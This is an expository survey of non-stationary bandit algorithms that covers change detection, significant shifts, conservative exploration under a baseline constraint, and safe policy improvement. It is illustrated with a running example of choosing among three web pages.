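Like the simulations of MASTER, these tests provide little evidence about forced exploration. By Gerogiannis and colleagues' formula for its rate, DAL would repeat its forced plays in a simulated linear problem with ten monitored actions only after about 166,000 rounds, more than three times the length of the run. In practice, DAL played each monitored action once after every restart and otherwise relied on the bandit algorithm's choices. This was enough to detect the changes because every simulated change redrew all the coefficients, which also altered the rewards of frequently played actions.

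DAL looks for abrupt changes and has no regret guarantee for gradual drift, but it had the lowest regret when the simulated rewards drifted steadily from one set of values to another over the whole run. In another test, the coefficients of a linear bandit took a random step in every round. DAL did better than WeightUCB, an algorithm that discounts old data, when the steps were small, and worse when they were large. Gerogiannis and colleagues suggest that small steps are hard to distinguish from noise in the rewards, so the environment is nearly constant for long enough to learn. With large steps, old data become misleading within a few rounds, so a learner that waits for an alarm restarts too late.

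### Significant shifts

A detector that responds to every change will restart the learner even when the best arm stays the same, and the learner then has to find that arm again. Suk and Kpotufe (2022) therefore count only significant shifts. An arm's regret becomes significant when, over some stretch of n rounds since the last significant shift, its gaps add up to at least about √(Kn). A significant shift occurs once this has happened to every arm.

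Suppose page B's click probability falls from 0.6 to 0.4 while page C's rises from 0.4 to 0.6. Page A has a gap of 0.1 throughout, so it becomes unsafe to show after 300 visitors, when both 0.1n and √(3n) equal 30. Page C starts with a gap of 0.2 and becomes unsafe after 75 visitors. By the time of the swap, only page B is still safe. It becomes unsafe 75 visitors after the swap, which completes the significant shift because no safe page is left. There would be no significant shift if B and C swapped back after 50 visitors, or if page A instead overtook page B by 0.01 for fewer than 30,000 visitors.

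Suk and Kpotufe's algorithm, META, tracks these shifts without knowing their number. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, gives its regret, without logarithms, as the smaller of

√(K(Z + 1)T) and √(KT) + (KV)^(1/3) · T^(2/3)

where Z is the number of significant shifts, which is never more than the number of times the best arm changes. If only one of 100 changes on the website is significant, the first expression is about 2,400 for a million visitors. Counting all 100 changes would give about 17,400.

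### The cost of an unknown variation budget

MASTER and META match the optimal worst-case rates without advance knowledge of how fast the environment changes. Zhang's preprint of October 2026 shows that such knowledge is still valuable in environments that change little and have little noise. Its main example has no noise, so one visit to a page reveals the page's exact click probability.

Suppose the company knows that no page's click probability will move by more than V in total. After showing each page once, it can permanently drop any page that is more than 2V behind the best, because it can never catch up. If V = 0.05, for example, the company can drop page C, which is 0.2 behind page B. If V is unknown, the company can never safely drop a page, however far behind it seems.

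To measure the cost of this, Zhang considers one arm with a constant reward of 1/2 and K − 1 others with a reward of 1/2 − g. At an unknown time, one of the others may rise to 1/2 + g. The learner knows all this in advance except whether, when and where the change will happen. If its regret without a change is r, then its regret in the worst case with a change is at least about

g²(K − 1)T / (8(r + g(K − 1)))

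as long as r isn't too large. This resembles Garivier and Moulines' trade-off, but their proof needs noisy rewards, and Zhang's shows that the trade-off remains when a single look is enough to detect the change.

A simple policy comes within a constant factor of the best trade-off. It tests the inferior arms at random in a share p of rounds and switches as soon as it finds an improved one. With g = 0.1, three arms and a million rounds, setting p to 0.14% loses 141 if nothing changes and at most about 283 if something does. Lowering p to 0.01% reduces the loss without a change to 10 but raises the maximum loss with a change to about 2,010.

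The trade-off implies a minimum cost of not knowing V. Without noise, the best possible regret for a learner that knows V is of order K if V = 0 and of order √(KT) if V = 1/2. Suppose a learner that doesn't know V always stays within a factor F of these rates. Its regret without a change is then at most of order FK, so by the trade-off its regret with a change is at least of order T/F. This must be no more than F√(KT), which requires F to be at least of order

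(T/K)^(1/4)

For three pages and a million visitors, this expression is about 24. But Zhang's proof guarantees a factor of only 1/128 of that expression, which exceeds 1 only when there are more than about 268 million rounds per arm. The proof therefore shows that the penalty grows with T, but not that it is large on an ordinary website.

It is also consistent with the optimal rates of MASTER and META, which allow the usual worst-case regret of order √T even if nothing changes. Zhang leaves open how well, in general, a learner can exploit low noise without knowing either the amount of noise or the variation budget.

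## Exploration budgets measured against a trusted baseline

An exploration budget limits how much reward a learner may lose by trying uncertain actions. Sliding windows and forced exploration set no such limit. The original budgeted algorithms assume that mean rewards never change. Even under that assumption, the learner has to decide how much loss it can safely risk before it knows how much reward its trials will lose.

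### Paying for the first trial

Wu and colleagues define the budget after t rounds as

budget = Σₛ μ(aₛ) − (1 − α) · μ₀ · t

where the sum runs over the arms the learner has played, μ₀ is the default arm's mean reward and α is the share of the default's earnings that the learner may give up. The budget must never be negative. It counts mean rewards, so a run of visitors who happen not to click doesn't breach it.

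The website requires 0.45 clicks per visitor (α = 10%), so each showing of page A adds 0.05 to the budget, each showing of B adds 0.15, and each showing of C subtracts 0.05. The company has to record zero clicks for an untried page, so the first trial subtracts 0.45 from the recorded budget. Nine showings of page A add that amount, so the tenth visitor can see a new page.

### Conservative UCB

Wu and colleagues' main algorithm, Conservative UCB, does the following in each round:

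1. Compute a confidence interval for every arm except the default. Its half-width is √(ψ/n), with ψ = 2 ln(Kn³/δ), where n is the arm's number of plays, K is the number of alternatives to the default and δ is the accepted probability of failure. Raise any negative lower bound to zero. Both bounds of the default equal μ₀, which the learner knows.
2. Find the arm with the highest upper bound, as an ordinary UCB algorithm would.
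3. Work out the lowest plausible budget after playing that arm. To do this, add up the current lower bounds of all past plays and of the proposed play, then subtract (1 − α)μ₀t.
4. If the result is zero or more, play the arm. Otherwise, play the default.

With probability at least 1 − δ, all the intervals hold in every round. The true budget is then at least as large as the recorded one, so it never becomes negative.

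These records can be very conservative. Suppose page B is the only alternative, δ is 5% and clicks match their expected numbers. B's lower bound stays at zero until 93 visitors have seen the page, and each of those showings needs nine showings of page A to offset it. B's recorded earnings then start to catch up. The company can stop showing A only after about 640 showings of B and 1,465 of A. By then it has lost about 147 clicks by showing A instead of B, although the true budget was never at risk because B is the better page.

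### Why Conservative UCB costs less than BudgetFirst

Wu and colleagues compare this algorithm with a simpler one, BudgetFirst, which plays the default for the first t₀ rounds and then runs ordinary UCB without further checks. If R is UCB's worst-case regret, the learner has to save R in advance. Each default play saves αμ₀, so t₀ = R/(αμ₀). If Δ₀ is the default's gap, the total regret can be as high as

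R + Δ₀t₀ = R · (1 + Δ₀/(αμ₀))

On the website, the factor in brackets is 3. UCB1's gap-free bound on expected regret was about 36,400 clicks for a million visitors. BudgetFirst needs a high-probability bound, but this figure gives an idea of the scale. Using it, the company would show page A to the first 728,000 visitors and would lose 72,800 clicks by doing so. With only 10,000 visitors, it would never try another page.

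Conservative UCB saves only what its next trial requires. To bound its regret, consider the last round in which it plays the default. It does so only because the recorded budget would otherwise be negative. The N₀ earlier default plays have added αμ₀N₀, so the other arms must have used up nearly all of that. After n plays, arm i can have taken at most

n · ((1 − α)μ₀ − μᵢ) + 2√(Ln)

from the recorded budget, where L is the value of ψ at n = T. The left-hand part is the arm's true shortfall, which is negative for a good arm. The right-hand part allows for uncertainty, since an arm's lower bound can be two margins below its true mean if its average is already one margin too low.

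UCB plays a bad arm with gap Δᵢ at most 4L/Δᵢ² + 1 times, so such an arm takes at most about 8L/Δᵢ. A good arm's surplus eventually outweighs its uncertainty, which limits what it takes to L/(Δ₀ + αμ₀ − Δᵢ). Dividing the total by αμ₀ gives the number of default plays, and multiplying by Δ₀ gives their regret. Apart from a small constant, this is at most

(8L/(αμ₀)) · Σ Δ₀ / max(Δᵢ, Δ₀ − Δᵢ)

Each term of the sum is at most 2, so the added regret is of order K log T/(αμ₀). Wu and colleagues' theorem has a 6 in place of the 8, but their printed proof allows for only one margin of error where two are possible. The difference doesn't affect the order. If the learner must also estimate the default's mean, their constant rises only from 6 to 7.

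For a million visitors, with δ = 1/T and the narrower intervals that rewards between 0 and 1 allow, L is about 28 and the added regret is at most about 6,700 clicks. That is less than a tenth of what BudgetFirst loses while saving. The difference grows with T because BudgetFirst saves enough to cover a loss of order √T, while Conservative UCB saves enough to cover a loss of order log T.

### The lower bound and the simulation

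Any algorithm that meets the constraint must have, in some environment, a regret of at least the larger of

K/(51.5αμ₀) and √(KT)/7.2

To see where the left-hand expression comes from, suppose that each alternative arm is worse than the default by D, except that one of them may be better by D. Checking an arm takes about 1/(4D²) plays, so checking all of them loses about K/(4D) in reward if none is better. The constraint caps this loss at αμ₀T. If D is below K/(4αμ₀T), the learner can't check every arm without exceeding the cap, and it may miss an improvement of nearly K/(4αμ₀) in total reward over the run.

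Conservative UCB is therefore within a logarithmic factor of the best possible worst-case regret. But the left-hand expression is larger only when the constraint is very strict. With two alternatives and a million visitors, α would have to be below about 0.04%, so the lower bound does not show that the website's 10% limit must increase regret.

The proof uses only the constraint at the end of the run, so allowing temporary violations would not improve the worst-case rate. Wu and colleagues' simulations suggest that allowing them still matters in practice. They used a default with a mean of 0.5, one arm with 0.6 and three with 0.4, and averaged about 4,000 runs of 10,000 rounds while varying α. A stricter constraint raised the regret of Conservative UCB relative to UCB. In longer runs with α = 10%, its average regret came close to UCB's, and having to learn the default's mean made little difference.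 Unbalanced MOSS, which limits only the final loss, had very low regret but broke the constraint in early rounds, when exploration is most useful.

### Less cautious records

*Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) separates the regret caused by the constraint from the regret caused by not knowing the true budget. In simulations, a version of Conservative UCB that could check the true budget had almost the same regret as unconstrained UCB, so most of the extra regret came from cautious estimates of the budget.

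Their algorithm, CLUCB2, makes two changes. It adds up the rewards it has actually received and subtracts a single margin from the total, instead of a separate margin for each arm. Also, when the UCB arm is too risky, it looks for other arms that fit the budget and plays the one with the highest upper bound if that bound is above the default's reward. Playing that arm can provide information, unlike playing a familiar default again.

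Garcelon and colleagues tested these changes on 70 random problems with ten arms, α = 5% and a million rounds. Even on the problem where CLUCB2 had the smallest advantage, the new records alone cut Conservative UCB's regret by 43%, the new choice of arm cut it by 12%, and both together cut it by more than 51%. They could not prove an improvement in the order of the regret bound.

*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2021) removes the margin. Its method, GenCB, counts past rewards at their actual value and assumes only that the next trial will earn nothing. If page A paid exactly 0.5 per visitor and B were again the only alternative, GenCB would need about 21 showings of A on average, compared with 1,465 for Conservative UCB.

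GenCB also guarantees that the learner's actual earnings never fall below the required level, whereas Conservative UCB protects expected earnings with high probability. GenCB's guarantee requires a default that always pays, such as a bank deposit. Real visitors to page A sometimes don't click, so no algorithm could give the company the same guarantee about clicks.

The added regret no longer grows with T. Ignoring logarithms, it is of order

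HΔ₀ / (αμ₀(Δ₀ + αμ₀)), with H = Σ 1/Δᵢ over the suboptimal alternatives

Each play of the default adds αμ₀ to the budget, and each play of the best arm adds Δ₀ + αμ₀. On the website, these amounts are 0.05 and 0.15. Once the learner plays the best arm often enough, its surplus grows faster than random fluctuations can reduce it, and the learner no longer needs the default. In simulations with 24 to 144 arms, the extra regret over ordinary UCB leveled off.

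Du and colleagues extend the method to investors who dislike fluctuating returns. They score each arm as ρ times its mean reward, minus its variance. Their theorem requires αρμ₀ to be above 2, so with the website's values the default's score would have to exceed 20. Variance can lower a score by at most 0.25, so the guarantee covers only cases in which fluctuations hardly affect the score.

### Linear and nonlinear predictions

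A company may already choose a different page for each visitor. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) therefore replaces the single default arm with a baseline policy and compares the learner's total reward with what that policy would have earned from the same visitors. Rewards are linear in d features. In Du and colleagues' version, d² replaces H in the added regret, up to constants and logarithms, and the added regret no longer depends on the number of actions.

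Garcelon and colleagues tested CLUCB2 in this setting on a dataset of joke ratings, with 40 jokes to choose from, α = 1% and 100,000 rounds. Its regret was less than half that of the 2016 algorithm.

Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2025), in *Conservative Contextual Bandits*, drop the linear assumption and let a neural network predict each action's cost. They require the learner's total cost to stay below 1 + α times the baseline's. Reliable confidence intervals for individual predictions are hard to obtain from a neural network, so their algorithm C-SquareCB draws actions at random instead. With K actions, each action other than the one with the lowest predicted cost has probability

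1 / (K + γ · (its predicted cost − the lowest predicted cost))

and the action with the lowest predicted cost gets the remaining probability. Suppose the predicted cost is the probability of no click, 0.4 for B, 0.5 for A and 0.6 for C. With γ = 100, the learner draws A with probability 7.7%, C with 4.3% and B with 88%.

Before playing the action it has drawn, the learner adds up the predicted costs of its trials and the known costs of its baseline plays. It then adds a margin of

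16√(m · (Reg + ln(4/δ)))

where m is the number of trials so far and Reg is a limit on how much worse the network's total squared error is than that of the best predictor in its class. If the sum is above the permitted cost, the learner plays the baseline.

This margin is so large that the learner would need about 46,000 showings of page A before it could stop using the baseline, even if predictions were perfect, Reg had its lowest permitted value of 1, and the learner always drew page B. The added regret grows with log T because the guarantee for the network's errors does. The theory also assumes that some function in the network's class gives the true expected costs.

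A second algorithm, C-FastCB, replaces T in the main term of the regret bound with the best policy's total loss, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the best policy fails in 1% of rounds, that term becomes about ten times smaller. The website would benefit little, because even page B gets no click from 40% of its visitors.

Deb and colleagues turned six classification datasets into bandit problems of 5,000 rounds. Both algorithms had lower regret than the 2016 linear algorithm, and both kept to the constraint in a comparison with versions that had no safety check. But the baseline always guessed the same class. With ten equally common classes, it would be wrong nine times out of ten, so these tests are easier than improving on a good existing policy.

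### Checking less often or in every round

A manager may review earnings only every few days, so Garcelon and colleagues also study a constraint that applies only at regular checkpoints. Between checkpoints, the learner may include in its budget what it could still earn by playing the baseline until the next one.

If the company checks every 1,000 visitors, it can show new pages to the first 100. Even if none of them clicks, showing page A to the other 900 brings in 450 expected clicks, exactly the required amount. Without checkpoints, the company could still make 100 such trials, but it would have to show A nine times before each one. Checkpoints let it gather evidence sooner, but it could be 45 clicks below its usual requirement after 100 visitors.

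The regret bound improves only if the checkpoints are far enough apart. With the proof's constants, that requires more than 100 million visitors between checkpoints when there are three pages. But in simulations of 20,000 rounds, the extra regret over UCB already fell as the interval grew. If checks can come at any moment, the learner still has to meet the constraint in every round.

*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter rule, under which each action's expected reward must be at least 1 − α times the baseline's. Earlier gains from page A can't offset a later loss, so page C is never acceptable. Page B would be acceptable, but the company could learn this from page A's clicks only if the pages shared features.

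### Budgets for each patient

In an MDP, playing the baseline doesn't always replenish the budget immediately. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that the total reward a policy has collected by a given time can differ considerably from what its long-run average implies. For example, a delivery robot that returns to its usual route may travel for some time before it receives any reward.

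A cumulative budget also lets a learner explore little on many patients and then use the whole budget on one. *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) therefore gives every episode its own exploration budget η. At each step, the method compares the baseline's expected future reward with the reward expected from taking the learner's action and then following the baseline. Any shortfall counts against η, and good actions later in the episode cannot cancel it.

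The baseline also improves over time. Before each episode, the algorithm recomputes it from all past data, using cautious estimates of each action's value. If the data show that a treatment works well, later patients must receive something nearly as good.

The learner begins with the optimistic UCBVI policy and switches to the baseline once the estimated shortfall exceeds η/2. If it started every episode by exploring, it would explore only the early steps. Xu and colleagues' algorithm therefore records the state where the learner switched. In the next episode, the learner follows the baseline until it reaches that state, then resumes exploring. If a session on the website has five steps and the budget covers two exploratory steps per session, the learner needs at least three sessions to assemble one complete exploratory session.

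This works only under two strong assumptions. Every policy must be able to reach every state from every other within half an episode on average, and no single action may have a cost above η/2. A patient's death violates the first assumption, and a potentially fatal dose can violate the second.

Xu and colleagues call the effect of their constraint negligible because the term it adds to the regret bound does not grow with the number of episodes. But for a million five-step episodes with ten states, three actions and η = 1, that term is about 900 times as large as UCBVI's main term.

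Their experiments are more encouraging. In a simulation of sepsis treatment based on hospital records, the algorithm's regret levelled off about as quickly as that of UCBVI and an earlier conservative algorithm with a cumulative budget. It usually stayed within the per-patient budget, while the other two exceeded it far more often.

In a simulation of HIV treatment, they used deep reinforcement learning and compared the highest return each method reached in 1,000 episodes. Their method scored between 3.72 and 3.84 million across three budgets, and the smallest budget gave the highest score. Ordinary Q-learning reached 3.82 million with many more violations, and a purely cautious method reached 3.75 million. Most of these differences are within the reported margins of error.

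## Staying above the baseline when rewards change

A learner observes its own rewards even when every arm is changing. But its exploration budget also depends on what the baseline would have earned, which the learner can work out only if the baseline's mean reward is fixed or if the learner keeps playing the baseline.

### A fixed default among changing arms

Conservative UCB estimates its budget from confidence intervals, which are valid only if each arm's mean stays the same. Wu and colleagues also give a strategy that doesn't need this assumption. The default must pay a fixed, known reward μ₀ in every round, but the other arms' rewards can follow any sequence between 0 and 1. Before round t, the learner checks whether

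total reward so far ≥ (1 − α) · μ₀ · t

If the learner would still meet the requirement after receiving no reward in round t, it follows an adversarial bandit algorithm. Otherwise it plays the default arm, whose reward is always larger than the increase in the requirement. The constraint therefore holds in every round with certainty, however the other arms' rewards change.

The price is higher regret. Let R(t) be a limit on the adversarial algorithm's regret that holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. Since the algorithm can be at most R(t) behind the default, the learner's total before round t is at least μ₀(t − 1) − R(t). The check can fail only if this is below (1 − α)μ₀t, which means that

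αμ₀t < R(t) + μ₀

The left-hand side grows in proportion to t and R(t) grows more slowly, so the check never fails after some round t₀. Total regret is at most R(T) + t₀. For an algorithm with regret of order √t, t₀ is of order 1/(αμ₀)², ignoring logarithms and the number of arms. The corresponding penalty for Conservative UCB, with fixed means, is of order 1/(αμ₀).

If page A's reward were always exactly 0.5, the theorem's constants would put t₀ at about 42 million visitors for two alternatives, α = 10% and δ = 5%. Conservative UCB's added regret was at most about 6,700 clicks over a million visitors. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the difference reflects a harder problem, a poor algorithm or a loose proof. The theorem is certainly pessimistic in one respect, because it counts a full click as lost every time the algorithm is forced to show page A.

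This regret is static, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the learner will follow changes in the best arm. The same argument works for an algorithm with low dynamic regret, if its regret bound also holds at all times with high probability. But with regret of order t^(2/3), t₀ would grow as 1/(αμ₀)³, so halving α would multiply t₀ by eight.

### When the default itself changes

Suppose the company has shown page B to 10,000 visitors, earning 0.6 clicks per visitor against a requirement of 0.45. Its budget is 1,500 clicks. Page A's click probability then rises from 0.5 to 0.8, but the company no longer shows page A to anyone. The requirement is now 0.72 clicks per visitor, so the true budget falls by 0.12 with each visitor, while the company still records a gain of 0.15. After 12,500 more visitors, the true budget is zero and the recorded budget is 3,375.

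Suppose instead that page A's click probability falls to 0.2 while the company's records still use 0.45 as the baseline. Each showing of page A then lowers the recorded budget by 0.25 rather than rebuilding it. The company has to decide whether to match what page A would earn today or to keep a fixed minimum income, which page A can no longer guarantee.

Existing methods for an unknown default don't solve this. Wu and colleagues have the learner estimate μ₀ from all past plays of the default, as if μ₀ were constant. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* allows the baseline's reward to differ from visitor to visitor, but the learner must either know it or infer it from fixed coefficients.

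Random sampling can estimate the past reward of a default that changes over time. If the company shows page A to 1,600 visitors at random times, it can estimate the page's average click probability over the whole period to within 0.025, with about 95% confidence, however that probability changed. Those 1,600 visitors are 16% of the total if there are 10,000 visitors, and 0.16% if there are a million. If page B's click probability is 0.1 higher throughout, showing them page A loses about 160 clicks.

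An accurate long-run average can still miss a recent change. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 103 showings are enough to tell a click probability of 0.8 from one of 0.5 with a 1% chance of each kind of error. If page A gets 1% of the traffic, collecting those showings takes about 10,300 visitors, and the company falls about 1,200 clicks short of its requirement in that time. The 1,500 clicks in its budget would cover the shortfall, but a company with fewer than about 1,200 would violate the constraint before it could detect the change.

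### Change detection under a baseline constraint

Little published work combines a conservative constraint with a default whose rewards drift. *Safety Aware Changepoint Detection for Piecewise i.i.d. Bandits* (Mukherjee, 2022) is an exception. It adds change detection to the approach of Wu and colleagues and lets the default's mean reward change along with those of the other arms.

His Safe Global Restart algorithm (SGR) plays the arm with the highest upper confidence bound if the recorded budget is at least zero, and otherwise plays the default. Like the GLR test, its change detector checks every way of splitting an arm's rewards in two. If the confidence intervals for the two parts don't overlap, SGR erases the data for all arms and resets the budget to zero. A second algorithm, Safe Local Restart (SLR), erases only the data of the arm that changed. SLR also uses forced exploration, but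 only when the budget allows.

The constraint adds regret of order log T / (αμ₀) for each change, where μ₀ is the lowest mean the default ever has. Mukherjee concludes that the constraint makes the problem no harder if the changes are far enough apart, but the spacing he requires is large. Suppose pages B and C swap click probabilities while page A falls from 0.5 to 0.4. With α = 10%, δ = 5% and a million visitors, the formula requires at least about 440,000 visitors between changes. Two-thirds of this comes from the time the learner might spend rebuilding its budget.

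The theorems bound regret, but they don't prove that the constraint holds between a change and its detection. During that time, the algorithms still calculate the budget from outdated rewards. They also play every arm once at the start, before they have any budget.

Mukherjee tested the algorithms on six arms over 8,000 rounds, with changes at rounds 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000. They had similar regret to change-detection algorithms without a constraint, while Conservative UCB kept playing the default. On a problem with 30 films from the MovieLens ratings dataset, SLR had the lowest regret. But α was 0.7 in the simulations, so the learner had to earn only 30% of what the default would have earned. These comparisons provide little evidence about a company that can give up only 10% of the default's earnings.

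### Baselines that already explore

A learner doesn't need to detect changes in the baseline to be protected against them if the baseline itself tries every arm. Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) prove this for an algorithm called DUET in *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm*. All rewards, including the baseline's, can change adversarially, as long as the changes don't depend on the learner's current random draw. The learner's expected total reward over T rounds then falls behind the baseline's by at most order log T.

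DUET mixes the choices of a learning algorithm with those of the baseline. It estimates losses in the same way as Exp3 estimates rewards. Two tests adjust the mixture:

- If the learning algorithm's estimated regret exceeds a set allowance, DUET doubles the allowance, restarts the algorithm and gives it less influence.
- If the baseline is behind the best fixed action by more than four times the allowance, while the learning algorithm has stayed within it, DUET doubles the algorithm's influence.

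The learning algorithm's gains over the baseline in earlier phases offset most of what it might lose in the latest phase.

The website could use this method if its existing policy showed page A to 90% of visitors and pages B and C to 5% each. This policy also earns 0.5 clicks per visitor, which already accounts for any clicks lost by showing B and C, and it reveals changes in all three pages. If the existing policy showed only page A, the guarantee wouldn't apply, and keeping the loss against the baseline to order log T could force regret of order T/log T against the best action. A baseline that regularly tries a harmful action would satisfy the condition, but matching its average reward wouldn't make those trials safe.

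DUET's guarantee holds in expectation at any horizon fixed in advance, whereas Wu and colleagues' constraint holds at every moment of a run. An earlier algorithm by Müller and colleagues (2025) keeps the loss against such a baseline below a constant, but it requires the horizon T as an input. DUET's regret is measured against fixed actions, so the learner may still be slow to follow a change in the best action.

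### Recent harm paid for by an old surplus

A learner can satisfy a cumulative constraint while currently performing very badly. In the earlier example, page B earned 6,000 clicks from 10,000 visitors, 1,500 more than the company required. If the page then breaks and gets no clicks, the company can show it to another 3,333 visitors before the average falls below the required 0.45 clicks per visitor. After a million visitors at the original click rate, the constraint would allow about 333,000 visitors without a click.

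A good bandit algorithm would usually leave a broken page much sooner, but the constraint doesn't require it to. *SHPRR* (2026) presents a method for finding the best arm under a limit on losses relative to a baseline. Because good arms also replenish the budget, which could let sampling continue forever, the method limits the total number of plays too.

The company could instead cap the surplus, discarding anything above C clicks. The budget is then at most C at the start of any stretch of visitors and at least zero at the end, so the company earns at least

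0.45n − C

over every stretch of n visitors. With a cap of 45, page B could go at most 100 visitors without a click. If page A's click probability stays at 0.5, showing it always adds to a budget below the cap, so the company can always return to safety.

A constraint over a moving window is stricter. Suppose the last 1,000 visitors must always average at least 0.45 clicks. After a long period at 0.6, the company can get no clicks from the next 250 visitors and still meet the limit, because the other 750 brought in 450. But when it returns to page A, each new visitor brings 0.5 clicks on average and replaces one who brought 0.6. The average immediately falls below the limit, even though the company is showing its safe page. A learner under a windowed constraint therefore has to plan for the good results that are about to leave the window.

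Caps and windows also leave less surplus to cover undetected changes in the default. When page A rose to 0.8, a budget of 1,500 clicks lasted 12,500 visitors, but a budget of 45 would last only 375. The company would then have to show page A to about 19% of visitors, instead of 1%, to detect the rise in time.

*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns a cumulative limit on safety costs into a limit for each step, which depends on the remaining budget, the remaining time and the current context. For instance, a budget of 1,500 clicks spread evenly over the next 10,000 visitors would let the learner fall 0.15 clicks per visitor below the requirement. A stricter option is a separate limit for each episode, like the per-patient budgets of Xu and colleagues. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning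 under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) applies such a limit to the learner's expected reward. Mukherjee's reset after each detected change also removes the old surplus, but he does this to simplify the proof and suggests carrying it over in practice.

### How fast a constrained learner can follow change

A baseline constraint limits how often a learner can test an inferior arm, and therefore how quickly it can notice an improvement. The following calculation does not come from a published paper. Suppose the learner plays the default most of the time and uses a share p of rounds to probe an arm with a mean reward of m. To earn the required amount on average, it needs

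pm + (1 − p)μ₀ ≥ (1 − α)μ₀, which gives p ≤ αμ₀ / (μ₀ − m)

With μ₀ = 0.5 and m = 0.2, the learner can probe the arm in at most one round in six when α = 10%, and at most one round in 60 when α = 1%.

Now suppose the arm's mean jumps from 0.2 to 0.7. The learner takes n probes and reports a change if their average is above 0.45, halfway between the two values. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probabilities of a false alarm and of a missed change are each at most exp(−2n · 0.25²), which is below 1% when n is at least 37. The table shows how many rounds it takes to collect these probes after the jump.

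| α | Largest share of probes | Rounds for one arm | Rounds for ten such arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16.7% | about 220 | about 2,200 |
| 5% | 8.3% | about 440 | about 4,400 |
| 1% | 1.7% | about 2,200 | about 22,000 |

If the arm stayed good for only 1,000 rounds, a learner with α = 10% would miss about a fifth of that time. With α = 1%, the improvement would end before the learner had made enough probes to detect it.

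Less dangerous arms aren't always faster to track. Page C's mean of 0.4 is close enough to the default's that the company can show the page to half of its visitors at α = 10%. But telling a mean of 0.4 from one of 0.6 takes 231 probes, so the company would need about 460 visitors to detect a rise to 0.6.

These delays assume that the learner knows both possible means and tests only once. At α = 10%, the delay for the arm at 0.2 rises from about 220 rounds to 370 if the learner has to count every probe as earning nothing. A learner that tests repeatedly also needs a lower error rate to avoid frequent false alarms. At one error in a million, the test takes 111 probes, or about 670 rounds.

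A learner that has already found an arm better than the default can explore much more. If it earns 0.6 between probes, it can probe the arm with reward 0.2 in 37.5% of rounds at α = 10% and in 26% at α = 1%, which shortens the delays to about 100 and 140 rounds. The strictness of the constraint therefore matters most when the default is the best arm the learner knows.

Slow change may not require this much exploration. In the earlier example of a change detector on a site with a million visitors, total loss was lowest when the company forced exploration in about 1.6% of rounds. Even at α = 1%, the constraint would allow that many probes of an arm at 0.2. A baseline constraint slows tracking mainly when it is strict and the environment changes quickly, or when there are many bad arms to watch.

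### Tracking change with limited feedback

All these calculations assume that the learner observes every reward it receives. Under a feedback budget it observes only some of them, so it can't know its exact exploration budget even when the default is fixed. If the company observes the outcome for 1,000 randomly chosen visitors out of 10,000, and 60% of visitors click, its estimate of total clicks has a standard error of about 150 clicks.

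Li and Li study feedback budgets without a baseline constraint. In full, their bound on dynamic regret for a feedback budget of B is of order

K^(1/3) · V^(1/3) · T / B^(1/3)

ignoring logarithms. They also show that no algorithm can achieve a better order. With three pages, a million visitors and V = 1, the expression is about 14,400 if the company observes every outcome and 31,100 if it observes one in ten.

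Their algorithm, HYQUE, doesn't need V as an input. Like MASTER, it runs copies of UCB1 over several time scales. Each copy begins with a batch of observed rounds, then chooses arms at random, in the proportions UCB1 chose them during that batch, without observing the results. For example, if UCB1 chose page B in 20 of 50 observed rounds, the copy shows page B with probability 0.4 in the unobserved ones. New copies start with fresh observations, which makes long periods without feedback unlikely. HYQUE also adds observations when it falls behind an even rate of B/T per round, so that it doesn't leave too much of the budget unused.

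Li and Li divide the regret into the loss in observed rounds, the loss from extending an imperfect choice of arms to unobserved rounds, and the loss from unobserved changes. The last two dominate when feedback is scarce. The upper bound also requires B to grow faster than T^(3/4) (about 31,600 for a million visitors) and V to be no more than √B/K.

HYQUE's change tests have the same large constants as MASTER's. With three pages, a million visitors and 100,000 observations, the lower of the two thresholds is at least about 69. The largest possible difference is 1, so HYQUE couldn't detect any change on this website.

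### Forecasting performance before deployment

A company can keep its existing policy and replace it only when a new one passes a test, instead of exploring continuously under a budget. Earlier such tests use average past performance, which can mislead when rewards change. Suppose page A's monthly click rate stays at 0.50 while page B's falls steadily from 0.70 to 0.52 over ten months. Page B's average is 0.61, but if the trend continues, its rate two months later will be 0.48, below page A's.

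Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, therefore test a policy's forecast performance. Their algorithm, SPIN, works as follows:

1. Split the past episodes into training data and test data. Use the training data to find a promising new policy.
2. For each test episode, estimate what the new policy would have earned, by giving more weight to actions that it would have chosen more often. Do the same for the existing safe policy.
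3. Fit a curve to each policy's estimated performance over time and extend it to the future episode of interest.
4. Calculate a confidence interval for each forecast. To do this, randomly flip the signs of the differences between the estimates and the curve, fit the curve again, and repeat many times to see how much the forecast varies.
5. Deploy the new policy only if the lower bound of its forecast is above the upper bound of the safe policy's forecast.

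SPIN forecasts the safe policy's performance in the same way, so it allows for that performance to drift too. Its test covers only performance in a future episode, so past gains over the baseline can't justify a bad policy.

SPIN requires every policy's performance to follow a smooth curve of a known general form, unaffected by the learner's past actions. Limiting how fast the environment can change would not be enough for a useful forecast because, as Chandak and colleagues show, small changes in transition probabilities can have large effects on total reward. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the discount factor is 0.99 and the transition probabilities for each action change by a total of 0.001 per episode, their bound allows a policy's total reward to change by up to 9.9 from one episode to the next, when the most any policy can earn is 100.

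They tested SPIN on a simulated recommender system with seasonal changes in users' interests, and on a simulator of type 1 diabetes in which patients' sensitivity to insulin varies. The safe policy was close to optimal at the start, and they aimed for at most a 5% chance of deploying a worse policy. The table gives the percentage of safety violations for the recommender system, averaged over 1,000 parameter settings for each method and speed of change.

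| Method | No change | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 0.0 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Safety test that assumes no change | 0.0 | 19.8 | 15.3 | 11.9 |
| Forecasts without a safety test | 9.4 | 37.6 | 40.2 | 38.6 |

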